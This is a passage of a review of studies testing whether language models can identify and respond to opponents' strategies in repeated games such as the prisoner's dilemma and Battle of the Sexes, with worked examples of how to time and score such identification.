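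The program's perfect score at 100 rounds is surprising. If the players drew their moves independently, as the study describes, a rock-biased player's moves should resemble a neighbouring strategy more than its own about a quarter of the time after 100 rounds. The games used may have been unusually clear, or the moves may have matched the target frequencies more closely than independent draws would. The surprising score does not undermine the finding about length, because such mix-ups should almost disappear by 1,000 rounds. An observer that used all the evidence would therefore improve over the same range in which the models got worse.

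The records were well within the length of text the models can take in, so the problem must have been how the models processed them. Counting and comparing hundreds of moves by reading leaves many chances for error, while a program can do it easily. Changing the layout did not solve the problem. With the 100-round records in a table, one row per round, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 72 to 98 per cent on the fixed-probability players but fell from 58 to 29 per cent on the reactive ones. The table may have made the moves easier to count but the link between one round and the next harder to see. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gain from the table.

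### Following a rule after naming it

The same study asked four of the configurations to name both players and then continue the game for another 1,000 rounds. Adding the continuation did not significantly change how often they named the players correctly. In a set of 100 games where naming was the only task, DeepSeek Reasoner named both players correctly in 75 per cent, GPT-5 in 67 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 23 per cent and DeepSeek Chat in 21 per cent.

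The models followed a reactive player's rule better when they had named it correctly, but a correct name did not guarantee that they followed it. Several models that chose the wrong label still followed the true rule more often than chance would explain, probably because they had picked a strategy that behaves similarly. In some cases, the share of continuations that followed the rule exactly matched or exceeded the share of correct names.

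In a long continuation, one wrong move changes the history that all later moves depend on. The researchers used teacher forcing to separate these knock-on errors from a failure to apply the rule at all. The model predicts one move at a time and sees the true history rather than its own earlier mistakes.

| Next move correct | DeepSeek Reasoner | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
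| In all games | 93.3% | 82.5% | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| When the model had named the player correctly | 97.2% | 89.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

The second row is more revealing because the reactive rules leave nothing to chance. A player who knows that the opponent copies the last move can predict the next one by looking up that move. When DeepSeek Chat named the player correctly, it predicted the next move correctly only two thirds of the time, compared with one third for guessing. When DeepSeek Reasoner named the player correctly, it nearly always predicted the next move correctly too, which suggests that its remaining errors in the long continuations came partly from difficulty keeping to the rule over many rounds. Like the other stronger models, though, it got slightly worse at following the rule early in a continuation and then held steady.

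The gap between naming a strategy and following it widened with harder rules. DeepSeek Reasoner also faced players that look back two rounds. One of them checks the opponent's last two moves and plays whichever move is missing. The model still identified such players well, but when it continued their play, it followed their rules exactly much less often. It often got most of the moves right in a stretch of 100 rounds but still broke the rule at least once.

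In a follow-up test, models continued a string of letters in which the probabilities of the next letter depended on the previous one, two, four or eight letters. When they depended on eight, most models largely stopped using the context, and giving them the rule as a full table of probabilities did not consistently fix this.

The opposite error, imitating a player closely but naming the wrong strategy, was also common. In 41.8 per cent of the 282 wrong identifications, the imitation's overall move frequencies were within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the true player's, and in 62.1 per cent they were within 0.10. Total variation distance is the smallest share of moves that would have to change to make the two sets of frequencies match.

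A wrong description can easily match a player's move frequencies. A player who copies a rock-biased opponent's last move will also play rock about half the time, so "rock-biased" fits its frequencies almost perfectly. The two descriptions differ only in whether the player's next move depends on the opponent's last one. After the opponent plays scissors, the copier always plays scissors, while a rock-biased player would still most likely play rock. An experimenter who checks only the frequencies would wrongly accept "rock-biased" as a description of the copier.

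### When the model describes the opponent in its own words

In all the tests so far, someone had decided in advance what an answer should look like. A model writing free text can give ideas that are on no list, but someone then has to decide which sentences count as naming the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) faced this problem on a large scale in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They held seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments between classic strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the models wrote a short rationale before every move, 31,949 in all. These models are all old now; the newest were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

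Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random tenth of these rationales and had two language models code them: a version of Gemini, and Claude 3 Haiku, which had played in one of the tournaments. One question was whether the player had hypothesised about the opponent's type. Gemini answered yes for 73.0 per cent of the rationales and Claude for 85.5 per cent. They agreed on 86.6 per cent, but two coders who say yes that often would agree on about 66 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders reached, was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

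In almost all the disagreements, Claude coded the rationale as modelling the opponent and Gemini did not. The percentages imply that this happened for about 13 per cent of the rationales, and the reverse for less than half a per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros read a sample of the disputed cases and found that the two coders had used different criteria. Gemini counted only rationales that stated an explicit hypothesis, such as that the opponent seemed to be playing tit-for-tat. Claude also counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as cooperating because the opponent had just cooperated. Claude's criterion would therefore include a player that simply followed tit-for-tat, provided it explained its moves.

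Neither coder had to judge whether the hypothesis was correct, so even the stricter figure of 73 per cent does not measure identification. Hypotheses about the classic opponents could be checked, since the researchers knew which strategy each one was playing, but marking them would not be easy. In one match, after six straight rounds of cooperation, Gemini wrote that the opponent was playing either always cooperate or something reciprocal like tit-for-tat. The opponent was playing win-stay lose-shift. A marker looking for the right name would fail this answer, but the opponent's moves fit all of these strategies, so Gemini was right to keep several of them open.

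In another free-text rationale, Gemini correctly described a program that alternates between cooperating and defecting, though it never used the program's name, Alternator. It also pointed out that the pattern had continued while Gemini itself defected five times in a row, which is the evidence needed to conclude that the opponent ignores the other player's moves.

Free text can also reveal errors that a label would not show. In a match against the random player, OpenAI's model wrote that both sides had cooperated in all four rounds so far, although the opponent had just defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros say such misreadings were rare.

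### Reading the opponent's program

A model that can read its opponent's source code does not have to infer anything from moves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on the code of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs from a public library of strategies. The models had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The correct answers came from running the programs.

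Each program came in three versions, to keep the models from relying on famous names. The first was the original. The second had no comments and used meaningless names for the strategies. The third used random strings for every name in the code, including those of functions and variables, although traces of the strategy's name survived in about 2 per cent of the programs.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, scoring 87.6 per cent on the originals, 88.0 per cent without the strategy names and 84.2 per cent on the fully disguised versions. Several models without built-in reasoning came close when the prompt told them to think step by step. GPT-4.1, for example, reached 85.1 per cent on the originals and 83.8 per cent on the disguised versions. Writing out their reasoning made a large difference for weaker models. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, scored 40.2 per cent on the originals when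 it had to answer at once and 79.7 per cent when it could work through the code first.

These scores can't be compared directly with those for naming a strategy from its moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would be right half the time, compared with about 5 per cent of the time when choosing from 19 labels. The right answer is also yes for always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, since none of them defects first. A model could therefore answer correctly without noticing how the program punishes a defection, even though the code states it. Asking how the program would reply to a defection in round 3 would test this.

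The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that use random numbers. The question itself may explain part of this gap. A program that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round has a 35 per cent chance of cooperating ten times in a row, so the correct answer can depend on luck.

Still, the code test isolates one possible cause of failure. If a model can work out a program's behaviour from its code but cannot name the same strategy from a record of moves, it has the concept of the strategy but struggles to infer the rule from the moves. No study covered here has given the same model both tests with the same strategies, so how often this happens is unknown.

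### What a correct label proves

The best models scored far above chance on the 19-label tests, where a random guess would name both players' strategies correctly less than once in 300 games. But with a list of labels, a model only has to find the best match, which it can do without determining whether any label is right. If the opponent played by a rule that is not on the list, such as copying the move from twelve rounds earlier, the model would still have to choose one of the labels. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* acknowledges that its test does not cover open-ended discovery of strategies.

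A label also means less if the model gives it too freely. A model that called every friendly opponent "tit-for-tat" would score perfectly in a test where every friendly opponent was playing tit-for-tat. Experimenters therefore need to count incorrect labels as well as correct ones. DeepSeek Reasoner recognized reactive players almost as often after 1,000 rounds as after 100. But the share of its "reactive" labels that were correct fell from 100 per cent to 68 per cent, so the label was much weaker evidence that a player was reactive after the longer record.

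Yin and colleagues argue that games are a poor test of reasoning about the unknown, because the strategies may already be in the models' training data. This is a serious concern for the prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat has been famous for over forty years. Recognizing a known strategy from its moves is still an achievement, and a human expert would do it in much the same way. The problem arises when a model recognizes the game and names its best-known strategy without checking that strategy against the record of moves.

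Payne and Alloui-Cros give several reasons to think their models were reasoning rather than remembering. The models played against other language models, whose play isn't described in textbooks, and against opponents that choose partly at random. They were not told when a match would end. They also played quite differently from one another, although they had presumably been trained on the same literature. These are good reasons to doubt that a model could have memorized a whole match, but they are weaker evidence that it identified its opponent's strategy, since a model can automatically give a familiar name to a sequence of moves it has never seen.

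Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner disguised the names, which kept models from identifying a program by its title alone. Accuracy dropped only slightly, which suggests that models do not depend much on the title. But tit-for-tat is only a few lines long and appears in many tutorials, so a model may recognize its structure whatever the variables are called.

Strategies that nobody writes about make a better test. The players that look back two rounds for a missing move nearly meet this standard, because they aren't well known outside the study that used them. DeepSeek Reasoner identified them well, so its success can't be explained only by how well known a strategy is. But the prompt described each of these rules, so the model had to recognize a rule rather than discover one. A harder version would leave out the descriptions and ask the model to predict the opponent's move after a sequence that hasn't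 yet come up.

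## Measuring the round at which understanding appears

A model that correctly names its opponent's strategy after 100 rounds may have worked it out in round 5 or in round 95. To find out when, an experimenter has to repeat the question during the game and decide which answer counts as understanding. Researchers have no standard measure for this. None of the studies covered here reports the first round in which a model named its opponent's strategy correctly while playing.

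Some studies came close to measuring when a model first understands its opponent's strategy. Xie and colleagues ran a version of their hide-and-seek game in which the model stated the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply in every round, but they reported the payoffs and not how soon the model identified the strategy correctly. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, had a model label its opponent and used the label to choose the model's move. The opponent was another copy of the same agent, so there was no known correct label to score against. Wang and Liu asked for labels repeatedly, but their model was watching the game rather than playing it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* supplies the whole record at once, so it can't show how many rounds the model needed.

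### A ten-round record

A made-up game shows how much the choice of measure matters. A model plays against tit-for-tat, and the five candidate strategies are the same as in the earlier example. The chance of another round is always above two thirds, so cooperating is the best response. The game happens to stop after round 10. Before each move, the experimenter asks the model which strategy it faces and how probable tit-for-tat is. The last column gives the probability that the ideal observer assigns to tit-for-tat after the same completed rounds.

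| Round | Model | Opponent | Model's label | Model's probability of tit-for-tat | Ideal observer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | Always cooperate | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 2 | C | D | Always cooperate | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| 3 | C | C | Tit-for-tat | 0.45 | 0.444 |
| 4 | C | C | Random | 0.35 | 0.889 |
| 5 | C | C | Random | 0.40 | 0.941 |
| 6 | C | C | Tit-for-tat | 0.60 | 0.970 |
| 7 | C | C | Tit-for-tat | 0.70 | 0.985 |
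| 8 | C | C | Tit-for-tat | 0.85 | 0.992 |
| 9 | C | C | Tit-for-tat | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| 10 | C | C | Tit-for-tat | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Suppose the evidence counts as sufficient once the ideal observer reaches 0.9, which happens in round 5. The candidate measures then give these results.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First correct round | First round in which the label is right | 3 |
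| Stable round | First round from which the label stays right to the end | 6 |
| Threshold round | First round in which the model's probability for the true strategy reaches a chosen level | 6 for a level of 0.6, 9 for 0.9 |
| Behavioural onset | First round from which every move is a best response to the true strategy | 2 |
| Comprehension lag | Stable round minus behavioural onset | 6 − 2 = 4 |
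| Delay behind the ideal observer | Stable round minus the first round with sufficient evidence | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Switch delay | Stable round for a new strategy minus the round in which the opponent adopts it | No switch here |

The model's lag was 4 rounds, but even the ideal observer was less than 90 per cent sure for three of them, so the model was only one round late. Its moves in rounds 4 and 5 also cannot have followed from its labels, because it cooperated while labelling the opponent random, and the best response to a random player is to defect.

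These numbers depend on conventions that an experimenter should state. If the ideal observer has to reach 0.95 instead of 0.9, the evidence is not sufficient until round 6 and the delay disappears. If the experimenter asks after each round instead of before it, a label based on five completed rounds is counted at round 5 instead of round 6, and the lag falls to 3. The delay behind the ideal observer stays at 1, since the observer's round also moves one earlier.

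The threshold round also rewards overconfidence. A model that reports 95 per cent certainty after two rounds will cross any threshold early whenever its guess is right. The probability can change even while the model is reasoning about a single move. Das and Dube followed their model's reasoning in round 14 against an opponent that always cooperates. The model started without any view of the opponent, then judged that the opponent cooperated in most but not all rounds, and corrected this only after rereading the history several times. Its measured confidence in round 14 would depend on when during the reasoning the experimenter measured it.

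### Lucky guesses and unstable labels

The correct label in round 3 was partly luck. The opponent had cooperated and then answered a defection with a defection, which fit both tit-for-tat and grim trigger equally well. The model picked one of them and then abandoned it.

Lucky guesses are common enough that using the first correct round as the measure can make a model seem to understand its opponent earlier than it does. A model that picks one of five labels at random each round has a 0.8 chance of being wrong each time, so its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, in five rounds and 0.89 in ten. On average, its first correct guess would come in round 5, even if it ignored all of its opponent's moves.

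The stable round is much harder to reach by guessing. A random guesser would be right in all of rounds 6 to 10 only once in 3,125 games. But it would be right in round 10 in one game out of five, and would then have a stable round of 10 or earlier under the definition. Requiring at least three correct labels at the end of the game cuts this to one game in 125.

Neither measure detects a model that calls every opponent tit-for-tat, because both equal 1 when the opponent really is playing tit-for-tat. The experimenter also has to check how early the model uses that label in games against other opponents.

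The stable round also depends heavily on how a game ends. If the model in the example had answered wrongly in round 9, its stable round would have been 10 instead of 6. If the game had stopped after round 3, the stable round would have been 3, because the lucky guess would have been the last answer. The model has more chances to answer wrongly in a longer game, so stable rounds from games of very different lengths can't be compared fairly.

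Sometimes there is no round after which the label stays the same. With the 50-round window that Wang and Liu used, even an ideal observer would occasionally have changed its label for the rock-biased player. The percentage of rounds with a correct label, which Wang and Liu reported, is a better measure then.

Experimenters must also decide which labels count as correct. Kang proves results about agents that need to identify the opponent only up to payoff equivalence. For agents that look one round ahead, two labels are equivalent if they give each of the agent's possible moves the same expected payoff in the current round. By that standard, "always cooperate" was a correct label in round 1 of the example, because tit-for-tat also opens with cooperation. This standard is sensible for an agent that only has to choose its next move, but it tests only the agent's forecast of the opponent's move.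 Testing whether a model has identified tit-for-tat requires the stricter standard.

### Games in which the model never understands

In some games the model never settles on the right label for its opponent's strategy, and leaving those games out of the average can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each play ten games of 30 rounds. Model A settles on the right label in four games, at rounds 4, 5, 6 and 7, and never does in the other six. Model B does so in all ten, at round 9 on average. Averaging only the successes gives 5.5 for A and 9 for B, so A looks faster even though it failed in most of its games.

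Counting each failure as round 30 gives A an average of 20.2, but that average depends on the length of the game. With 50-round games and the same failures, it would be 32.2. A better measure is the share of games in which the model had settled on the right strategy by each round. For A, this share reaches 40 per cent in round 7 and stays there.

When games stop at random, some end before the model identifies the strategy. A game that ends after round 12 without a correct label shows only that the model needed more than 12 rounds. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to account for patients who leave a trial early, works here too. For each round, the experimenter takes the games still running without a correct identification and calculates the share in which the model fails again. Multiplying these shares up to a given round estimates the probability that the model has not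 understood by then. The method needs a milestone that does not depend on later rounds, such as the third correct label in a row, so the stable round cannot be used. It also assumes that the end of the game is unrelated to the model's progress, which is true if a random number decides it.

Games with too little evidence, such as those in which both players cooperate throughout, belong in a separate group. Counting them as failures would penalize the model for cooperating.

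### Asking without changing the game

Repeatedly questioning a model can change the play that the experimenter wants to observe. Xie and colleagues compared models that returned only a move with models that first stated the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply. Each match had 50 rounds, and each round was worth 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

The questions raised GPT-5.4's average score by 9.0 points, or four to five more rounds won per match, when it played as the hider against an opponent that models how the other player learns. Both prompts contained the same descriptions of possible strategies, so the gain came from having to answer. As the seeker, GPT-5.4 gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Against a win-stay lose-shift program, Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, scored 26.8 points lower with the questions as the seeker and 31.9 points lower as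 the hider, a loss of about 16 rounds out of 50. The Qwen comparisons are weaker because the researchers ran the versions separately and one of the hider prompts contained an ambiguous instruction. Still, an experimenter who asks for the strategy in every round cannot assume that the model would have played the same way without the question.

One remedy is to ask the question in a separate copy of the conversation. The experimenter saves the prompt as it stood before round 6, adds the question to a copy, records the answer and discards the copy. The original conversation continues without the question. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* also uses a separate prompt to ask about the opponent's move probabilities. Asking several copies helps because a model's answers vary. Five copies per round would add only 50 calls to a ten-round game.

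A copy's answer shows what the model can infer from the record when asked. The playing model was not asked and may not have made the inference, so a correct answer from the copy in round 6 does not prove that the player knew the strategy by then. The two also have different information if the player wrote private reasoning in earlier rounds that the copy lacks.

Another option is to use recorded games, as Xie and colleagues did for their forecasting tests. All models then see the same moves, and no answer can affect the next round. But a model that reads a finished record cannot defect to see how its opponent responds, so this method does not measure its ability to produce evidence about the opponent's strategy.

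### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

The best-known measurements by round come from Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, a preprint later revised and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They measured the models' forecasts and moves but did not ask them to name the opponent's strategy. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

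GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. If both choose football, player 1 earns 10 points and player 2 earns 7, and if both choose ballet, the points are reversed. The prompt labelled the options with neutral letters, listed all earlier rounds and gave the total number of rounds as ten. GPT-4 had to reply with one letter, at a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

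One partner was a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. People who play this game repeatedly often settle on taking turns this way. The program ignored GPT-4's moves, so GPT-4 could have earned the most, 85 points, by matching it in every round. GPT-4 instead chose football, its preferred option, in all ten rounds and earned 50.

Akata and colleagues checked whether the wording or the payoffs had caused this. They changed the order and names of the options and replaced points with dollars or coins, but GPT-4 still did not alternate. When they gradually shifted the payoffs from favouring football to favouring ballet, it repeated whichever option it now preferred. For the journal version, they added two cover stories, a cooking competition and a joint project, and got the same result.

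A follow-up experiment tested whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern or had seen it and not acted on it. When asked, as a player, to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards. When shown the same kind of game as one between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. The pattern was the same in both cases, so the two-round difference came only from how the question was framed.

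Both figures are slightly too early. The program chose football in every odd round, so a model that always predicted football would also have been right in rounds 3 and 5. The first correct prediction that this habit can't explain is ballet, which GPT-4 predicted in round 6 as a player and in round 4 as an observer. Round 4 is still as early as anyone could reasonably expect, because a two-move cycle takes three rounds to identify under Yin and colleagues' rule for repeating patterns.

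As a player, GPT-4 could therefore predict the program's moves by the middle of the game, but it did not begin to alternate its own moves within ten rounds. The researchers then had it predict the partner's move before using that prediction to choose its own, a method they called social chain-of-thought prompting. With this method, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 6 according to the preprint and round 5 according to the journal article.

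The two dates seem to describe the same game. The journal article reports that GPT-4 matched the program in 80 per cent of rounds and chose football in 70 per cent. Both percentages fit a game in which GPT-4 chose football in rounds 1 to 5, then alternated between ballet and football through round 10. In that game, its unbroken run of matches starts in round 5, the behavioural onset, and its first choice of ballet comes in round 6. This sequence earns 71 points, compared with 50 without the prediction step and 85 for a perfect match.

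The prompt also helped against a program that always chose ballet, where GPT-4's matches rose from six rounds to nine. But when the alternating program was player 1 and GPT-4 was player 2, they matched in 30 per cent of rounds with the prediction step, compared with 50 per cent without it. All these percentages are multiples of ten, which is consistent with each coming from a single ten-round game. If so, one game per condition is too few to establish the round at which GPT-4 typically starts to alternate, or to show that the prompt helps whether GPT-4 is player 1 or player 2.

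A separate experiment with 195 people also supports the prompt. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher when GPT-4 predicted their move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt made no clear difference to their scores but slightly increased mutual cooperation. The prompt also made people more likely to believe they were playing against another human.

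In Kang's formal version of social chain-of-thought, the agent predicts the opponent's most likely next move and plays the best reply to it in that round. This helps explain why the method suits the Battle of the Sexes, where the best reply is to match the opponent's move, which is also how to coordinate with a partner who alternates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply within a round is always to defect, so an agent following this rule would never cooperate. GPT-4 did cooperate with people, which suggests that the instruction to predict first influenced its play without making it follow the rule strictly.

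In the prisoner's dilemma, Akata and colleagues also paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. They describe this as unforgiving, but it is also the best response, since the program keeps cooperating whatever GPT-4 does. When they told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds. Its moves from round 2 onwards were the same whether or not it knew the strategy, so we cannot tell from them when it worked the strategy out. When they instead told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

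It is hard to say whether newer models would alternate without help. Affonso had 25 models play the Battle of the Sexes, some of them against scripted opponents, but the published coordination rates of 0.62 to 0.85 combine this game with other coordination games. Other studies pair models with each other, so there is no fixed strategy to identify. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the game, GPT-4o reached a moderate level and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, playing with copies of itself, scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in a group of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes, on a scale where 1.00 is the best joint result. Some recent models still have trouble coordinating in this game, though the cause may be unrelated to understanding the partner's strategy.

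### When the opponent changes its strategy

Another way to time understanding is to change the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game and count the rounds until the player adjusts. Singh and colleagues did this in the prisoner's dilemma in September 2025, comparing unnamed language models with ten people. They write in the abstract that the models rival or surpass human adaptability, but in the introduction that the models adapt more slowly and less well than people.

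Their data support the abstract. The table shows the results after a switch, where fewer rounds mean faster adaptation.

| Player | Rounds to recover | Cooperation after the switch | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Language model | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8% | 4.01 |

The model recovered 1.7 rounds sooner. The introduction also mentions a difference of 24.5 rounds, which matches nothing in the table. The paper concludes that people cooperated more in the long run, but the table shows a higher cooperation rate for the model.

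This is weak evidence that models adapt faster than people in general. The model was the best performer in an earlier part of the study, while the human figure is an average over all ten participants. Singh and colleagues do not explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard errors, the difference of 1.7 rounds is about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. If they are standard deviations, the difference is probably real.

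The average payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the cooperation rates. A player who cooperates in 66.8 per cent of rounds can average at most 3.66 points under the usual payoffs, even against an opponent who never defects, yet the table gives 4.01. The two columns may cover different parts of the game, but the paper does not say so.

A larger problem is that Singh and colleagues describe players as recovering when their cooperation rate returns to its level before the switch. That makes little sense when the opponent has switched from cooperation to constant defection, because the best response is then to stop cooperating for good. By this measure, a player who never noticed the switch and kept cooperating would have nothing to recover from. The paper's table even gives recovery times for opponents that never switched, 3.2 rounds for people and 2.1 for the model.

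In a better test, researchers would ask the model to name the opponent's strategy before every round, each time in a separate copy of the conversation. They would count the rounds from the opponent's switch to a new strategy until the model names that strategy and keeps naming it, and compare this delay with that of an ideal observer who knows that a switch may happen. They would also include games without a switch, to catch models that report a change after every surprising move.

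A player's moves cannot replace these questions, however quickly the moves change. Suppose an opponent that has always cooperated starts to defect in round 21 and never stops. A player using tit-for-tat loses that round, then defects from round 22 on, which is the best response. No player could react sooner, since both move at the same time. But the tit-for-tat player does this just by copying the opponent's last move, without recognizing that the opponent's strategy has changed.

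## The rules that describe a model's own play

A language model might play like the tit-for-tat player in the last example. To find out, researchers look for an algorithm that predicts the model's moves. The algorithm can be anything from a named strategy to a short computer program.

An algorithm describes a model's play well if it correctly predicts the model's move, or the probability of each move, after each history. Different algorithms can produce the same moves from the same histories, so a good description doesn't show that the model carries out that particular algorithm. It also doesn't show whether the model understands its opponent.

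### Three players with the same moves

The table shows the first six moves of three players against each of three opponents in a long prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. One player uses tit-for-tat and another uses grim trigger. The third cooperates in round 1, then learns the opponent's strategy from the experimenter and plays the best response.

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Informed player |
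|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | C D D D D D | C D D D D D | C D D D D D |
| Alternates, starting with C | C C D C D C | C C D D D D | C D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat, but defects by mistake in round 2 | C C D C D C | C C D D D D | C C C C C C |

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player with full knowledge all make the same moves against the opponent that always defects, so a researcher who tested a model only on this opponent could not tell which of the three describes it. The three players move differently against the other two opponents. Tit-for-tat always responds one round late to the alternating opponent, so from round 2 on it averages 2.5 points a round, while constant defection would average 3.

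A good fit to tit-for-tat doesn't prove that a player lacks understanding. A player who understands the opponent well may still choose to copy its moves because that encourages cooperation. The fit shows only that, in the games observed, the player could have chosen its moves from the opponent's last move alone.

### Matching moves to textbook strategies

In 2024, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They then used a method from experiments on people to estimate how likely each of several hand-written strategies was to have produced a model's moves. Grim trigger fitted Llama 3 best at every probability. It also fitted Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best when the opponent cooperated up to about 60 per cent of the time. Above that, always cooperate fitted them best. Tit-for-tat never fitted any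 of the models well.

Play against these opponents could not show whether a model labelled "grim trigger" was punishing its opponent for defecting. An opponent that cooperates half the time first defects in round 2 on average, so grim trigger defects in about 98 of the 100 rounds. A model that cooperated at first, inferred that its moves did not affect the opponent's and rightly defected from then on would get the same label.

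Fontana and colleagues also measured how often a model played the opponent's previous move. A high rate doesn't by itself show copying, because a player who always defects would match an opponent that defects 90 per cent of the time in about 90 per cent of rounds. The best description of a model could also change with the prompt. Against constant defection, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the latest ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50.

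A trained classifier can replace the hand calculation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated artificial games in which players followed always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, and trained several programs to recognize the strategy from the moves. The best program, a neural network that reads the moves in order, was right about 94 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of moves were random errors. They applied it to games played by language models and kept only the cases in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9.

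The 94 per cent figure applies to players known to use one of the four strategies, but language models may use none of them. Grim trigger, the best fit for Llama 3 in the earlier study, was not among the four. Filtering by confidence doesn't solve this, because a classifier can assign high confidence to the closest of the four strategies even when the player uses none of them.

Short games can also make strategies impossible to tell apart, because ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four. Huynh and colleagues counted every strategy that matched the moves, so a model that cooperated with a cooperative partner in every game would get a share of one third for each of the three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shares were close to that, with 31.7 per cent for always cooperate and 29.6 per cent for win-stay lose-shift. Llama 3.1 405B was further from it, with 46.5 per cent for win-stay lose-shift.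 The shares also depended on the language of the prompt, and always defect was most common in Arabic.

### Asking for the whole rule

Researchers can fill the gaps in a record by asking the model about outcomes that never came up. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described a single completed round to each model and asked for its next move. They did this 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes, and also asked for an opening move 50 times, using the neutral labels L and R. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated in each case.

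| Model | Opening | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the model defected | Both defected | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | near 0 | 27 | near 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
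| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player didn't. Generous tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, except that it sometimes cooperates after a defection.

With a complete rule for each model, Pal and colleagues could calculate how it would fare against any opponent. They call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. A rival is a strategy that never earns less than its opponent. In an endless game, all five models' rules were partners. When the game had a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, only the rules of GPT-4o and Llama were still Nash equilibria, meaning that no opponent could earn more against them than a copy would.

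GPT-4o's grim trigger qualifies as a "partner" strategy, though a player can follow it without any view of who the opponent is. The method could not have found such a view in any model, because each prompt contained at most one round of play, which is too little to identify an opponent. Whatever the models answered, their answers would form a reactive rule.

The rules were also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When a stated chance of stopping replaced the words "several rounds", Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. Adding a sentence that told the models to maximize their own points made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always. When the prompt included the last two rounds, Claude defected after a cooperative round if the other player had exploited it in the round before, so the rule based on only one round was incomplete.

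Pal and colleagues then let the models play one another. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. This agrees with the table but tests only its first two columns of numbers, because mutual cooperation was the only outcome. When the models knew that round 10 was the last, only GPT-5 defected in that round. Defecting in a known last round is the best move against any opponent, so it is not evidence that GPT-5 understood the one it was playing.

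*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes models by a fixed depth of reasoning about other players. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each of the four. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in an earlier study, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Teo concludes that the type of game determines the models' level of reasoning, and that they keep to that level without updating their beliefs about the other players.

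The steady contributions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each group consisted of copies of one model. If the others contribute steadily, even a player who updates its beliefs every round has no reason to change. The largest model's behaviour in an announced last round is stronger evidence, since it usually contributed as much as before. Teo presents the fixed level as a description of behaviour and makes no claim about the model's internal computation.

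### Two agents that echo each other

Reactive rules can do harm when both players use them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), pairs of agents played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many rounds there would be. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The software reversed each chosen move with 10 per cent probability, and in the silent version the agents could not exchange messages.

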